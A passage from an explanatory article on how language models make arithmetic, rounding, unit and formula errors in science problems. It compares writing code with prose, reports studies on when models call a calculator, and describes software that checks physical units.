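| Qwen-3.6-27B, reasoning on | 88.5% | 85.5% | +3.0 |
| GPT-5.5, reasoning off | 90.8% | 88.1% | +2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash, reasoning off | 81.7% | 83.1% | −1.4 |
| Qwen-3.6-27B, reasoning off | 79.4% | 80.3% | −0.9 |

Code raised accuracy by three points at most, and two models did slightly better in prose, so large arithmetic slips must be rare in these models' textbook solutions. Slips of less than 5% could be more common, since they are marked correct with or without code. With reasoning on, about half a point of GPT-5.5's two-point advantage with code comes from prose attempts that reached the length limit, not from arithmetic.

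Prose used about 1.5 times as many tokens as code. The longest problem Ran and colleagues describe has 11 parts, and its program took fewer than 40 lines.

Small models can lose accuracy because they write faulty programs. When Ran and colleagues told Qwen-3.5-9B to return only code, with no reasoning first, its score fell from 63.4% to 52.7%. The number of problems for which it never produced a working program rose from 2 to 37 per run. In their example, a problem about a tornado, the model got the physics right, but its program failed because it had not filled in the given values.

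#### A lost minus sign

The two conditions differed more on some individual problems. One asks for the flow of water vapour near a cloud droplet. Fick's law gives it as

F = −D × (change in moisture per metre) = −2 × 10⁻⁵ × 7.5 = −1.5 × 10⁻⁴,

where D measures how fast vapour spreads and the minus sign gives the direction of the flow. In prose, only 6 of 18 attempts kept the sign. Models wrote the law correctly, then said they were calculating the magnitude and gave a positive number. With code, 14 of 18 attempts kept it. In a program, the line with the formula also produces the answer, so the sign disappears only if the model leaves it out of that line. Ran and colleagues chose this problem to illustrate a difference, so the gap is not typical of the test.

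#### A calculation with many rounds

The particle-diameter problem from the previous section shows another advantage of code. For two charges, the diameter D satisfies

D = 2 × 100 × C(D) / C(100),

where C is the correction for air resistance and the lengths are in nanometres. With a common version of the correction, repeated substitution turns a first guess of 100 into 200, 130, 167, 144, 157, 149, 154 and 151, and the values settle near 152. It takes five rounds to get within the test's 5% tolerance. The problem also asks for the diameters with three and four charges, which need rounds of their own.

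In prose, the model has to write out every round and calculate a new correction each time. It can stop after any round and still have a plausible diameter. In a program, the model writes the calculation once, and `for _ in range(100)` repeats it a hundred times. The successful program that Ran and colleagues print uses such a loop to repeatedly halve an interval around the answer, and returns 151.5.

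Over all the runs, though, models solved this problem in 13 of 18 attempts with code and in 12 with prose. Code makes it easy to repeat a calculation, but some models wrote the same shortcut into their programs instead.

### When models call a calculator

Outside such tests, the model usually decides whether to use a tool. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested how well four small models make this decision on 4,000 arithmetic problems. Each model first tried every problem ten times without a calculator. If it got a problem wrong at least once, it was counted as needing the calculator for that problem. The model could then choose whether to use a calculator.

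| Model | Problems where it needed help | Called the calculator on these | Called it on the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 578 | 76% | 45% |
| Qwen3-4B | 834 | 30% | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,623 | 26% | 14% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2,085 | 25% | 31% |

Three of the four models answered without the calculator on at least 70% of the problems where they needed it. Llama-3.2-3B called it more often on problems it could reliably solve alone than on problems where it needed help. Some missed calls still led to correct answers, because a model that fails once in ten tries is usually right.

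Models can also call a calculator and still get the answer wrong. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) had models multiply two to seven numbers of up to four digits each. Qwen3-30B-A3B called the calculator on 97% of the problems and got nearly all of them right. Mistral Small 3.1 called it on only 11% and got 29% right. Llama-3.2-3B called it every time and got almost none right. When Wu and colleagues required Llama-3.2-3B to use the calculator, it got 166 problems wrong that it had answered correctly without the tool. They attribute this to the model failing to use the tool properly or to work its output into the answer.

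Larger models also miss useful tool calls. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 often answered GSM-Hard problems without the calculator when using it would have corrected the answer. *From Proof to Program* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 ran code on 99.8% of mathematics problems chosen to encourage code, and GPT-5 on 73.7%. These rates don't apply to public chatbots, where users often cannot tell whether an answer came from a tool.

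#### Why the decision goes wrong

The models' activations indicate whether a task needs a tool more accurately than their decisions do. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict this need from six models' activations, and the probes reached an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96. About a third of the tasks involved calculation, and the others tested knowledge or following a procedure. Cheng and colleagues likewise found that most wrong decisions arose in the step from this internal signal to the model's action.

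Instructions are a crude way to improve models' decisions about when to use tools. When Sun and colleagues told models that tools were expensive, the models made fewer necessary calls as well as fewer unnecessary ones. For Qwen3-4B, each avoided call reduced accuracy about 2.5 times as much on hard tasks as on easy ones. Asking Llama-3.1-8B to reason first about whether it needed a tool reduced its accuracy from 79.5% to 31.2%, because it wrote that it would call a tool but never produced a valid call. In *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026), a Gemma-3 model never called the calculator when given instructions written for Qwen3, but called it 12.2% of the time with different instructions.

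An unnecessary call to a calculator usually wastes only time and money, but it can lower accuracy. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 scored 11.49% lower with tools than with reasoning alone, and attributes the loss to the text that the calls added.

### Software that checks units

Ordinary code does not track units. If a variable holds 5, the code does not record whether this means 5 grams or 5 kilograms. Other software stores the unit with the number.

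The basic method describes every quantity by seven exponents, one for each SI base unit, as *Automated dimensional analysis for PDEs* (2026) does for simulation equations. Force has the unit kg·m/s², so its exponents are 1 for kilograms, 1 for metres, −2 for seconds and 0 for the other four. Multiplying two quantities adds their exponents. Two quantities can be added or subtracted only if all seven exponents match.

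*Decidable By Construction* (2026) gives the example of a program that subtracts mass times acceleration from a force. Both quantities have the same unit exponents, so the subtraction is valid. If the programmer writes velocity instead of acceleration, the exponent for seconds is −1 instead of −2, so the software rejects the program before it runs.

This check alone would not detect grams used in place of kilograms, because both measure mass. But if every value has a unit label, the software can convert between units. In the cloud problem, it would automatically cube the conversion from micrometres to metres, preventing a trillionfold error.

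A person or model still has to supply the right labels. In *AI Buckingham* (2026), a language model assigns the exponents, and a second step compares them with stored records of physical quantities and can trigger one revision. The program in *Symbolic Augmentation Closes a Canonical-Equivalence Blind Spot in Neural Fact-Checkers* (2026) works on finished text. It extracts the quantities from a summary and its source, converts them to common units and compares their dimensions and sizes. It needs a source that contains the right value, which a newly calculated answer usually doesn't have.

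Many errors leave the units intact. The models that left out a factor of two in the cyclone problem still gave answers in metres per second. Even a correct conversion can be wrong for a particular problem. A converter turns 18 months into about 78.3 weeks, because a year is slightly longer than 52 weeks, but the deposit formula needs 78.

### Which errors each tool removes

| Kind of error | Calculator | Program | Unit-checking software |
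|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Removes it from every expression the model sends | Removes it, including in repeated steps | No effect |
| Rounding | Removes it within an expression, but the model can round between calls | Removes most of it, because values keep about 16 digits between steps | No effect |
| Unit | No effect | No effect unless the model writes the right conversion | Catches mismatched dimensions and converts labelled values |
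| Formula | No effect | No effect | Catches it only if the dimensions do not match |

A program can still round wrongly if the model tells it to, or if the model enters a constant with too few digits.

Running code doesn't correct a wrong formula, because the computer evaluates whatever program it is given. It correctly evaluates `50000*(1+0.05*1.5)` as 53,750, but that formula leaves out the bank's weekly compounding. Some models also used a wrong formula on a problem in Ran and colleagues' test about the height at which rising air forms cloud. They divided a temperature difference of 6.08 degrees by 9.8 degrees per kilometre and got 0.62 km. The correct answer is 0.76 km, because the dew point, the temperature at which water condenses, also falls with height. GPT-5.5 without reasoning made this mistake in all three prose attempts and in none with code, but Qwen-3.6-27B without reasoning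 also wrote the wrong formula into its program.

Repeating the request may not reveal such an error. On a problem about the density of saturated water vapour, 21 of 48 runs with code left the same term out of the formula. The computer executed each of these programs correctly, but the answers were wrong.
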